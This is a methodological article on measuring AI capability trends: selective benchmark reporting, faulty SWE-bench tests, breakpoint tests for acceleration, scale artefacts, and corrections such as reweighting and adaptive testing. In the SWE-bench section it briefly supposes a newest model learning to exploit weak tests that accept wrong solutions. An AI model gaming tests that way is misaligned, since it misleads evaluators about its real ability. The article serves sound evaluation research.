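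Reports also drop benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models (2026)* found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The likely reason is saturation, although the study notes that developers may also omit a benchmark for cost or strategic reasons. Omitting a saturated benchmark loses little information about the new model, but it can weaken the link between early and recent years if few models have been tested on both the old and new benchmarks.

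The direction of the resulting bias depends on which models' scores come from developers. Zhu recorded who produced the scores on each of his 64 benchmarks and found that developer-reported scores were concentrated in the older benchmarks used for linking. If developers mostly published good results, and independent evaluators tested more of the recent models, the older models would look too strong and the estimated trend would be too flat. If developers became more selective over time, the estimated trend would be too steep.

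The size of the error in the trend depends on how large the advantage becomes. For example, if selective reporting adds 0.1 capability units to the estimates for new models but added nothing two years earlier, the trend would be too steep by 0.05 units a year, about a tenth of the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured.

Independent evaluation reduces selective reporting, but evaluators still choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues explain that the collection behind their index comes from Epoch AI, which gives priority to benchmarks that cover economically valuable tasks, are widely used and are not yet saturated. The last criterion depends on how current models perform. Epoch AI also requires the benchmarks it runs itself to be easy to run, which may favour short questions over long projects.

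METR's policy is to publish a horizon for every public model for which it has a defensible estimate, so an unimpressive result should not keep a model off its list. But METR doesn't evaluate every important model. In August 2026 its list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, and it tends to prioritize evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

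### Repairing faulty items

Evaluators who look for faulty items often start with those that models fail. This is efficient, but the fault rate they find applies only to the items they checked. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a prominent example. The benchmark has 500 real software problems and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's fix works. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had checked 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

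It would be wrong to conclude that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, because problems with this fault collect among those that models often fail. If $r$ is the share of problems with the same fault among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit, the share in the whole set is at least

$$\frac{82 + 362\,r}{500}$$

If none of the unaudited problems are faulty ($r = 0$), 16.4% of all the problems are faulty. If 5% of the unaudited problems are faulty, the overall share is 20%. It reaches 59.4% only if the unaudited problems are faulty as often as the audited ones. That is implausible, because models solve the unaudited problems more often, and they can solve a problem only if its tests accept their solution.

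We can't tell from the audit how often tests have the opposite fault of accepting wrong solutions. Models rarely fail problems with this fault, so a search among frequent failures will miss them. If evaluators repair only the faults that lower scores, the faults that raise scores will remain.

Such a repair can also change the shape of a trend. Suppose three successive models, released a year apart, solve 300, 360 and 400 of the 500 problems, and none of them solves any of the 82 faulty ones. Their scores are 60%, 72% and 80%. Removing the faulty problems raises the scores to 72%, 86% and 96% of the remaining 418. If an analyst treats the benchmark as a single item with a ceiling of 100%, the yearly gains are 0.54 and 0.44 logits before the repair and 0.89 and 1.28 after it, so an apparent slowdown becomes an apparent acceleration. The gains before the repair are wrong because the true ceiling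 was 83.6%, but the gains after it are right only if the remaining problems have no important faults. If all three models pass 20 of those problems only because the tests accept wrong solutions, the correct scores on the other 398 are 70%, 85% and 95%, and the gains are 0.90 and 1.28 logits. These undetected faults have little effect on the trend because every model benefits from them. They would distort it more if only the newest model had learned to exploit the weak tests.

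## Fitting the trend and testing for acceleration

An analyst estimating a rate of progress from index values has to choose which models to include, what start date to use, and what kind of line to fit. These choices matter even more for testing whether progress has sped up, because that requires comparing two rates.

### From index values to a rate

Analysts usually fit the trend only to frontier models, meaning those with a higher index value at release than any earlier model. Companies also release many small, cheap models, so a trend line fitted to all models would partly reflect which models companies choose to sell.

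The analyst then fits a straight line to the index values $y_i$ against the release dates $t_i$. Least squares gives the slope

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

A model's influence grows with its distance from the average date $\bar t$, so the first and last models matter most.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the slope $b$ is in points per year. The index has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary. A time horizon $h$ has a true zero, so analysts fit the line to $\ln h$, and the doubling time is $\ln 2/b$. If $\ln h$ rises by 2.84 a year, the horizon doubles every 89 days and grows about 17-fold in a year.

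Ho and colleagues fitted such a line to their frontier models from 2023 onwards. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To express this in working time, they compared their capability values with METR's horizons for the models that had both. The logarithm of the horizon rose by 3.69 per unit of capability, and this line accounted for 85% of the variation. A gain of 0.55 units a year then corresponds to a doubling time of about four months. (Their main text says about five, but the calculation in their footnote gives four.)

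### Why the highest estimates run too high

Selecting record-setting models biases their estimates upward, just as keeping a model's best score across several settings does. If equally able models have estimates with independent errors and the same standard error, the highest of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, the highest of five 1.16, and the highest of ten 1.54. With a standard error of 1.5 index points, these biases are 0.8, 1.7 and 2.3 points.

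If this excess stays the same from year to year, it raises the whole line without changing its slope. The slope changes if the number of close competitors or the precision of the estimates changes. If the number of close competitors grows from two to ten over two years, the excess grows by 1.5 points, which adds about 0.7 points a year to the slope. With five competitors throughout, halving the standard error from 3 points to 1.5 would reduce the slope by about 0.9 points a year.

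Both changes may have happened. In the index values that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026, the 90% interval is 9.3 points wide for GPT-4, 3.2 for o3 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Part of this uncertainty applies to the whole scale and doesn't favour one model over its neighbours, so the real excess is probably smaller than these widths suggest. The bias is too small to explain a doubling of the measured pace, but it could explain a difference of a point a year.

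Fitting only record-setting models also hides periods without a record. Claude Fable 5 set the last record, 162.5, on 9 June 2026, although the data include models released up to mid-August. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, and the fit excludes it even though the difference is well within the margin of error. By 13 August, Epoch AI's fitted line had risen to 164.5, two points above Fable 5's score. That score was still inside the 90% prediction interval, so the gap isn't evidence of a slowdown, but a longer pause would also have left the fitted slope unchanged until a model set a new record.

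Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of choosing the data points. The first uses record-setting models, the second uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the third uses the best value available on each day. The fourth draws straight lines between records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same under all four.

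Analysts with inside access can also include models that the public hasn't seen. According to the website Globaia, METR used Anthropic's variant of the index in a November 2026 assessment of the company and got a higher figure than Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. A change in which models count as frontier can therefore look like a change in the pace of progress.

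### How much depends on the starting point

On METR's enlarged task suite, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year for models since 2019, 6.9-fold since 2023 and 17-fold since 2024 (doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days). These estimates aren't independent because the three periods overlap, and the estimate for the shortest period uses the fewest models. Starting the series where the points seem to turn upwards also gives a faster rate than average, even if the turn is only noise.

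Ho and colleagues found a similar dependence. When they added their sparse data from 2019 to 2022, the overall pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

A single model can affect a fitted trend as much as several years of data. In its September analysis, Epoch AI found that the index had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among other models. It fitted the reasoning trend to 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5. It fitted the other trend to 10 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which only had to beat earlier non-reasoning models to be included.

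GPT-4 is unusual in that second series because it led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by just 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, eight more record-setting models without reasoning added another 11 points.

Without GPT-4, the line fitted to Epoch AI's published values rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and reasoning models improve about 1.3 times as fast as other models instead of 2.2 times. GPT-4 shouldn't simply be left out, because the year in which no model clearly beat it is a real part of the history. But its index value is uncertain. With all other values unchanged, the slope would be 8.8 points a year if GPT-4 were at the lower end of its 90% interval and 4.7 if it were at the upper end.

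Much of the contrast therefore comes from one slow year at the start, and models without reasoning also improved quickly during 2024. Both facts make it harder to attribute the whole change in pace to reasoning.

### Testing for a change of pace

A common test fits a line that may bend once:

$$y=a+b_1t+(b_2-b_1)\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b_1$ before the breakpoint $\tau$ and $b_2$ after it. A computer tries many dates for $\tau$ and keeps the one that fits best. In the data from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of two they had set for detecting an acceleration. With the older data included, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break fell in mid-2024. The April date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

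Ho and colleagues checked this test on simulated models whose capability rose steadily and then faster, and on simulated benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and fitted the index to the scores. With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

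They then simulated progress that never sped up. The test still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

Fast detection makes false alarms likely, because a slope measured over a short period is very imprecise. If $n$ models are spread evenly over $T$ years and scatter around the trend by $s$, the standard error of the slope is about

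$$\frac{s\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt n}$$

A slope fitted to four models over three months, with a scatter of 0.05 units, has a standard error of about 0.35 units a year, which is as large as the slope before April 2024. With sixteen models over a year, the standard error falls to 0.04. Searching for the best-fitting breakpoint makes false alarms even more likely, because the search picks the date at which random scatter looks most like a change.

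At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real doubling by at most 2.6. This would raise a 20% probability of a doubling to at most about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to prompt further investigation and caution against relying on it alone.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the index back to December 2021 and finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the index rose about 8 points a year before the acceleration and about 15 after it, and warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

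| Series | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data from 2023 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, by type of model | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.2 |
| The same values without GPT-4 | 11 points a year | 14 points a year | 1.3 |
| METR's horizons, analysed by Epoch AI | – | – | 1.4 |

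The first two rows show nearly the same result. One of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 points on the current index, judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so their slopes correspond to about 8 and 16 points a year. The close agreement between the rows is reassuring about the calculation, but both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, so any flaws in that collection would affect both.

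Epoch AI used a stricter test in its April 2026 report. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, predicted the later points, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the error over the following six months. Epoch applied the test to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and separate indices built from mathematics questions and from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

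The first three series showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and improved two to three times as fast as the others. For WeirdML, one straight line predicted best. The researchers suggest that WeirdML is unlike the tasks developers have recently trained their models on, because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. They also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too few to detect a break reliably.

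Predicting unseen results is a better test than comparing fits to the same data, but the researchers already knew about the jump when they decided to separate reasoning models from the rest. Five of the eight curves could only stay straight or bend upwards, so the test was better at detecting a speed-up than a slowdown. The researchers point out that the three series that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, which are easy to grade automatically. Other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

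### Curves that agree about the past

Several of the upward-bending curves predicted each series nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. Different curves can look alike for years and then separate quickly. Suppose two horizons start equal, and after $t$ years one has gained $4t$ doublings and the other $3t+0.5t^2$. During the first two years they never differ by more than half a doubling, which is less than the uncertainty of many individual horizons. After four years, the second is 16 times as long as the first.

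METR fits an exponential trend, which is a straight line in $\ln h$. To defend this choice, it cites its original study, in which an exponential fitted the models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

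A later Bayesian reanalysis tested four shapes for growth in ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. It used METR's current suite, with models up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

All four curves fitted about equally well. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) were all about 0.067, and they scored almost the same on a second measure of predictive accuracy. But their forecasts were very different, with the levelling-off curve almost never reaching a horizon of one month and the other three all reaching it eventually. The forecast date depended mostly on which shape the analyst had considered plausible beforehand.

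In response, a METR researcher suggested that results back to 2019 would rule out some of the shapes. The analyst added the older models, but the shapes still fit almost equally well. The older data did show a visible bend that a single smooth curve did not fit well.

This equality is less surprising given that the statistical model let each AI model lie above or below the trend. An AI model's ability could therefore be estimated from its results on other tasks, whatever the trend's shape, so the accuracy scores are probably a weak test of the trend. Epoch AI used a more demanding test, checking its curves against models released later, and still couldn't settle on one curve. More runs per task would hardly help, because the evidence about the trend's shape depends on how many models there are and how many years they span.

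Forecast intervals usually assume that the trend stays straight. For 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gives an index value of 170 for the next frontier model, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval allows for errors in the index values and for scatter around the line, but not for a change in the line's slope.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

All these tests assume that a ten-point gain means the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. Temperature scales have this property, since going from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is as large a change as going from 70 to 80. The essay on the y-axis, cited earlier, argues that no current measure of AI capability has this property.

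METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than all the progress from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings in a long series. The task results don't determine which scale is right. The essay suggests that human working time may rise exponentially with difficulty, in which case steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

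The same ambiguity affects acceleration. If someone replaces capability $C$ with an increasing function $g(C)$, all models keep their order, but the pace becomes

$$\frac{d\,g(C)}{dt}=g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

A doubling of pace disappears if $g'$ is half as large above the break as below it. In Epoch AI's September data, models without reasoning score between 126 and 138 points and reasoning models between 137 and 162. Since the two groups barely overlap, a scale that shrinks differences above 137 would make their slopes equal. The one-time jump would remain, because in early 2025 the best reasoning models were clearly ahead of the best models without reasoning.

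A test for acceleration depends on the exact spacing of the index values far more than a claim that models have improved does. The overall picture doesn't depend much on that spacing, according to the essay, and index values and plain ranks correlate at about 0.97.

A better reply is to ask about something with natural units. METR's horizon is measured in human working time on METR's kind of tasks, so its doubling time is meaningful whether or not an hour measures ability. The date on which a model first solves half of a particular benchmark is also meaningful. The essay makes a similar case for specific questions, or economic measures, over claims about capability in general. With such measures, an analyst can still report an acceleration, but only in the measured task lengths or scores.

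### Whether two indices share one artefact

The break in 2024 seems more credible because it appears in both the Epoch index and METR's horizons, but the essay explains how benchmark design could make this agreement weak evidence. When benchmark builders aim their tests at current and upcoming models, they influence both how hard the tests are and how steeply scores rise with ability. If builders switched to tests on which scores rise more steeply at about the time reasoning models appeared, steady progress could look faster from then on.

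The timing fits for the Epoch index, because many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The slopes of newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as large as those of older ones, or twice as large if the fit does not penalize large values.

Steeper benchmarks distort the index only if the fit gets their slopes wrong. If their true slopes are twice those of older benchmarks and the fit puts them at 1.5 times, it overstates gains on the new benchmarks by about a third. This would make steady progress look like an acceleration of 1.33, well short of the measured 1.95. The calculation is rough, since slopes estimated without the penalty are noisy and models also have scores on older benchmarks. The rest of the acceleration would have to come from something else, such as the new benchmarks having differently shaped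 curves or measuring a different mix of skills.

METR's suite has a similar break between its single steps of software work and the longer HCAST tasks. A long task often requires many steps to succeed in a row, which makes its success rate more sensitive to ability. If a one-logit rise in ability takes a model's success rate on single steps from 88% to 95%, its success rate on tasks that need ten such steps goes from 28% to 62%, a gain of 1.4 logits. METR's fit uses one slope for all of a model's tasks, so it can't adjust for this difference. According to the essay, total scores on the suite began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models had completed the single steps and begun to succeed on HCAST tasks.

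WeirdML shows no acceleration, which also fits this explanation. It is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, so it has no transition from old to new tests. But Epoch AI's explanation, that developers hadn't trained for such tasks, also predicts no acceleration, so the result can't distinguish between the two.

Such a seam could exaggerate the difference between the pace before and after 2024. It wouldn't by itself make the later pace keep rising, because models pass the seam only once. The 38% false-alarm rate doesn't account for this risk, because the simulated benchmarks got steadily harder regardless of what the models could do.

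### Refits that could settle part of the dispute

In the discussion of the essay, a reader proposed checks that could find such an artefact. One is to refit the index with other common curves instead of the logistic and see whether the acceleration remains. Another is to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, so that builders can't have designed them in response to it. The reader also suggested letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before the benchmark and models released after it.

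Nobody appears to have published any of these tests of the 2024 break. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line, they compared only how well the two versions fitted the scores and didn't report whether the break remained. Epoch AI's eight curves describe how capability changes over time, so they don't change the curve that relates capability to benchmark scores.

Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks from 2024 or later that leading developers had publicly reported with those from the same period that they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about two months of progress at the recent pace, but the difference was not statistically significant. This slightly eases the concern that developers train for particular benchmarks. Because the test excluded older benchmarks, it can't show whether the move from older to newer ones created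 a break.

The essay predicts that the acceleration will survive a change of curve and shrink only slightly when models are scored on older benchmarks. Given that prediction, a refit that confirmed the acceleration would add little support, but one in which it disappeared would be strong evidence against it. The essay undervalues the test with older benchmarks, because if steeper new benchmarks caused most of the acceleration, scoring models on older ones should reduce it noticeably.

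That test has problems too, because the strongest models have saturated many older benchmarks and developers have had time to train for them. The essay also proposes simulating steady progress with benchmark curves of slightly different shapes. If small differences could make the pace appear to double, the break in 2024 would be much less convincing. If it took differences far larger than those in real benchmark data, the shared artefact would be an unlikely explanation.

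## Correcting for an unrepresentative item set

Correcting for how benchmark builders chose the items often requires new runs, or records of which candidate items they discarded and why, whereas refitting an index with another curve or on older benchmarks uses existing scores.

### Running old models again on a fixed panel

An evaluator can run every model on the same fixed set of items, with the same supporting software, prompts and number of runs. This fills in missing results and replaces the zeros recorded for models that benchmark builders used to filter items. It also removes the effect of developers publishing only their better results.

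Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues showed that large panels are feasible by giving 65 models the same 109,564 items from 27 benchmarks (*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, 2026). But they left reasoning models out of their main analysis because those models cost more to run and have extra settings, such as how long to reason. A panel for measuring progress has to include reasoning models, so it needs a fixed rule for those settings. It also needs old models that can still be run. Companies can withdraw models they host, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it again.

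Fresh runs don't remove the effect of quirks. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, B's gain over A was 13.5 points on the items that A had failed, although its true gain was 7.5. Builders could correct this by also keeping a random sample of the items they would otherwise discard. Suppose they keep all 400 items that A failed and a random 60 of the 600 that it solved, so that each of the 60 stands for ten. In fresh runs B gains 13.5 points on the first group and 3.5 on the second, and the weighted gain is

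$$0.4\times13.5+0.6\times3.5=7.5$$

In general, each item gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is its probability of entering the set. This works only if the builders know those probabilities and gave every candidate item some chance of selection. The weighted estimate can also be imprecise. With only 60 items from the larger group, the standard error of the gain is about 4 points with one run per item, and eight runs per item reduce it to about 2 points.

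A fixed panel also becomes less useful over time, because models saturate its easier items and developers may train on any that are public. It therefore needs some items far too hard for current models and a subset that is kept private.

### Reweighting to a stated target population

When a set has too many items of one kind, an analyst can weight each kind by its share of the target population. This is post-stratification, and the corrected score is

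$$\sum_g W_g\,\bar s_g$$

where $W_g$ is the target share of group $g$ and $\bar s_g$ is the average score on its items. The analyst needs a label for every item and a defensible source for the shares.

Suppose a set has 80 coding items and 20 others, but coding makes up 30% of the target population. A new model raises the coding score from 50% to 73% and the score on the other items from 50% to 60%. The raw gain is 20.4 points, and the reweighted gain is 0.3 × 23 + 0.7 × 10 = 13.9 points. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because each of the 20 other items now counts more than nine times as much as a coding item. The 100 items are then about as informative as 39 equally weighted ones.

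No weight can represent a kind of task that is absent. If 20% of the target population is visual work, and the set has none, the gain is

$$0.3\times23+0.5\times10+0.2\,x=11.9+0.2\,x$$

where $x$ is the unknown gain on visual work. If it lies between zero and the gain in coding, the total lies between 11.9 and 16.5 points. An analyst who just rescales the other two weights to add up to one gets 14.9, which amounts to assuming that visual work improved by 14.9 points too. Reporting the range is more honest.

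The groups must also reflect why items entered the set. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles and had to drop those with no acceptable rewrite, which could leave too many easy questions. It grouped the questions by their average score across all the tested models and restored each group's original share. This is reasonable when the chance of dropping a question depends on its general difficulty, but it works poorly when the filter is based on one model. In the example above, grouping items by the average of A's and B's true success rates lowers the gain only from 13.5 to 11.8 points, because among items with a middling average, the filter has mostly kept those on which A is weak and B is strong.

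Analysts also disagree about what share each group of items should get. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) contrasts calculating one interval for a stated mixture of groups with keeping a separate guarantee for each group. Separate guarantees are more useful for a public index because readers can apply their own weights.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% horizon by average success over tasks drawn from a given distribution. Changing the weights on task families changes that distribution, and therefore also changes what the horizon measures.

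### Choosing the models that link two sets

An analyst linking an old benchmark to a harder successor can reduce bias by leaving out every model the builders used to filter items. This works only if the builders name those models, and some bias remains if the other models resemble them. In the earlier example, linking through filter model A alone overestimated later models by 0.19 logits. Linking through other models whose quirks correlate with A's at 0.5 still overestimates them by about 0.1 logits.

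Dropping a linking model also makes the link noisier. If quirks have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, going from four linking models to three raises the random error from 0.35 to 0.41 logits. When the quirks are unrelated, dropping the model removes a bias of only 0.05 logits. In a chain of links, dropping A would reduce the expected squared error only after about 18 links. Replacing A with an unrelated model that has been run on both benchmarks is better.

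Sometimes no suitable model exists. For example, ActuBench kept the questions on which all its evaluated models did worst, so someone would have to run new models on both the old and new sets.

### Matched comparisons and chained indices

Statistical agencies have a similar problem, because products appear and disappear between price surveys. Their matched-model index compares each product's price with its price a month earlier and ignores products on sale in only one of the two months. Multiplying the monthly changes together gives a chained index. For AI capability, a matched comparison would use only items that both models attempted, and a chained index would add up the gains in logits between successive models. Switching to a harder benchmark would then not lower the series by itself.

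However, matched comparisons miss any change that comes with new products. In Zhu's study of AI prices, the list price per token (a word or part of a word) of models already on sale fell by about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu also calculated a hedonic index, which relates prices to capability to estimate the price of a given level of capability in each month. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The two rates differ because developers sold more capable new models at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. A matched comparison of capability has the same weakness when two models solve nearly all of their shared items. The measured gain is then almost zero, however much better the newer model is at harder work.

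The rate also depends on the window. February and September 2025 account for half the total fall, and from January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Starting one month later lowers the yearly rate from 40% to 35%, and ending one month later raises it to 52%.

The 52% figure was the headline result of the first version, from August 2026. Zhu dropped the final month in a November revision because its prices came from live web pages, while all earlier prices came from archived ones. The median change was zero for the 203 models priced in both July and August, so the apparent fall came from the change of source. A capability series should be checked the same way whenever its software or data source changes, by comparing the models that appear both before and after the change.

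Changing the unit from tokens to completed tasks removed the finding. One version of the per-task index rose 36% a year, another more than doubled, and a third fell 38%. Each covered a different period, and each had an interval that included zero change. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, from July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew the first version's per-task result in the revision.

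### Items that behave differently by family or generation

If newer models have trained on some items, those items will look easier for them than their ability predicts. A test for differential item functioning adds one term to the logistic model:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=a_i(\theta_m-b_i)+\gamma_i G_m$$

$G_m$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\gamma_i$ is the advantage that newer models have on item $i$ over older models of equal ability. The same test works for two companies' models. An analyst can drop items with large $\gamma_i$ or give them a separate difficulty for each group.

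Shifts in item difficulty can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared items in English with the same items in other languages. On average, 48% of the tested items in MGSM and 32% in MMLU worked differently in the other language. The mean absolute shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Estimation error contributes to these means, because random errors in either direction count as shifts. Changing the language is also more drastic than moving to a new generation of models.

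Testing whether an item shifts between generations takes many models. With 20 old and 20 new models, one run each and abilities equal to the item's difficulty, the standard error of $\gamma_i$ is about 0.63 logits, so the test would usually miss even a true shift of one logit. Old and new models of equal ability are also scarce, since capability and release date have a rank correlation of 0.88 on Zhu's scale. Most matched pairs would consist of a large old model and a small new one, so a difference between them might be due to size rather than generation.

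The test also compares each item with the others, so if newer models had trained on every item equally, no item would stand out and the models would just seem more able. A difference also doesn't prove that an item is faulty. If Claude models do unusually well on tasks carried out on a computer, and the target population includes such tasks, removing those items would leave a real strength out of the estimate.

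### Refits without one benchmark or domain

A simpler check is to remove one benchmark or domain, refit the whole index and see how much the trend changes. Suppose ability rises by 1.0 logit a year in coding, 0.9 in mathematics, 0.6 in science and 0.3 in visual tasks, and the index weights them equally. The full index rises by 0.70 logits a year, compared with 0.60 without coding and 0.83 without visual tasks. Removing one domain at a time is more informative than refitting on random subsets of benchmarks. But if the index omitted a fifth domain in which ability had hardly improved, none of these refits would show it.

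Analysts should compare the distances between models as well as their ranks. When Zhu refitted the capability scale without the six linking benchmarks that had behaved differently for models from different years, the models' ranks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The estimated yearly fall in prices changed much more:

| How Zhu treated errors in capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six |
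|---|---|---|
| Drew repeatedly from the plausible values | 40% | 29% |
| Shrank uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month | 53% | 30% |
| Took each estimate as exact | 59% | 32% |

The interval for the change includes zero in the first row, which uses the method Zhu chose in advance, but not in the other two rows.

A trend also depends on how far apart the models' scores are, so a high rank correlation is poor evidence that the trend is robust. Still, the refit hardly affected the rise in average capability among the models on sale, which was 1.48 standard deviations before the refit and 1.55 after. It mainly changed the relationship between capability and price. The result is a good reason to repeat the check on a capability trend, but it doesn't show that such a trend would change.

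### Estimating capability from solved items

When models solve every item in a set, how they solve the items might still distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests this on past models. For each half-year, the researchers counted an item as saturated if the three most capable models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They used the remaining items to measure the new models' true capability, then tried to predict it from transcripts of only the successful runs on saturated items.

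The best method asked a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and judge the relative capability of the models that produced them. It then used earlier models of known capability to convert these judgments into a prediction. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, or a typical error of about half a unit on the ability scale. Methods based on text statistics, numerical summaries of the text or scoring one transcript at a time had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01.

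The baseline assigned every new model the average capability of the earlier ones and had an error of 1.37. This error is easy to beat because the baseline assumes no progress. Adding the usual half-year gain would probably have reduced the error, but an evaluator trying to measure a trend couldn't assume that gain.

| Domain | Baseline error | Error with paired transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
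| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Only the improvements in coding and cybersecurity were statistically significant. In coding, the method also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even without their hidden reasoning.

This method failed badly on the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models from early 2025 and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. The judge's scores for the reasoning models were two to three units too low. An index relying on this method would have missed much of the jump that later analyses found, so the method can't yet replace harder items when a new kind of model appears.

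The test may also have a selection effect. The harder items are those that at least one of the three leading earlier models failed, so bad luck and quirks could make those three look weaker than they are. The researchers held item difficulties fixed, which corrects for general difficulty but not for quirks. If the effect is large, it exaggerates the gap between old and new models, and therefore the baseline's error.

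### Rating items by the demands they make

An item's difficulty in a fitted index depends partly on which models evaluators happened to test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) instead rates items by what they require. Its 18 written scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual an item is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A question about what someone with a false belief will do might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

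Zhou and colleagues compared a language model's ratings with human ones, then used the model to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks on the scales. They then ran 15 AI models on the items. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, defines a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues note that a model's profile requires only its own results, whereas earlier factor analyses needed results from a whole population of models.

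To correct a trend, an analyst could use the ratings to check whether later item sets demand more knowledge or reasoning than earlier ones, then reweight the sets to a common mix. An analyst can also use them to explain why tests with the same label give different results. Microsoft gives the example of a model that scores above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

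Predictions based on the ratings were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that solves 80% of the items. The researchers report that their method beat predictors based on the items' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

Demand ratings don't correct for selecting items because a particular model failed them. Two items can have identical ratings even though model A fails only one of them, and a test builder who keeps only that one still favours later models. Harder items are also needed to locate a model on the scale if it solves nearly everything at the top level, even though the researchers say that their scales don't saturate because higher levels can always be added. The ratings would also have to come from the same language model throughout,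 or a change of rater could look like a change in the items.

### Choosing informative items

Adaptive testing picks each item according to the model's earlier answers. Krumdick and colleagues first estimated the properties of all items from 55 models. For each of ten other models, they then repeated three steps:

1. Estimate the model's abilities from its answers so far.
2. Choose the item whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions for the target tasks.
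3. Run the model on that item and record the result, whether right or wrong.

The experiment was repeated with 20 random divisions of the models. After 16 items, a model's predicted scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Accounting for the number of tokens each item requires reduced the total needed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

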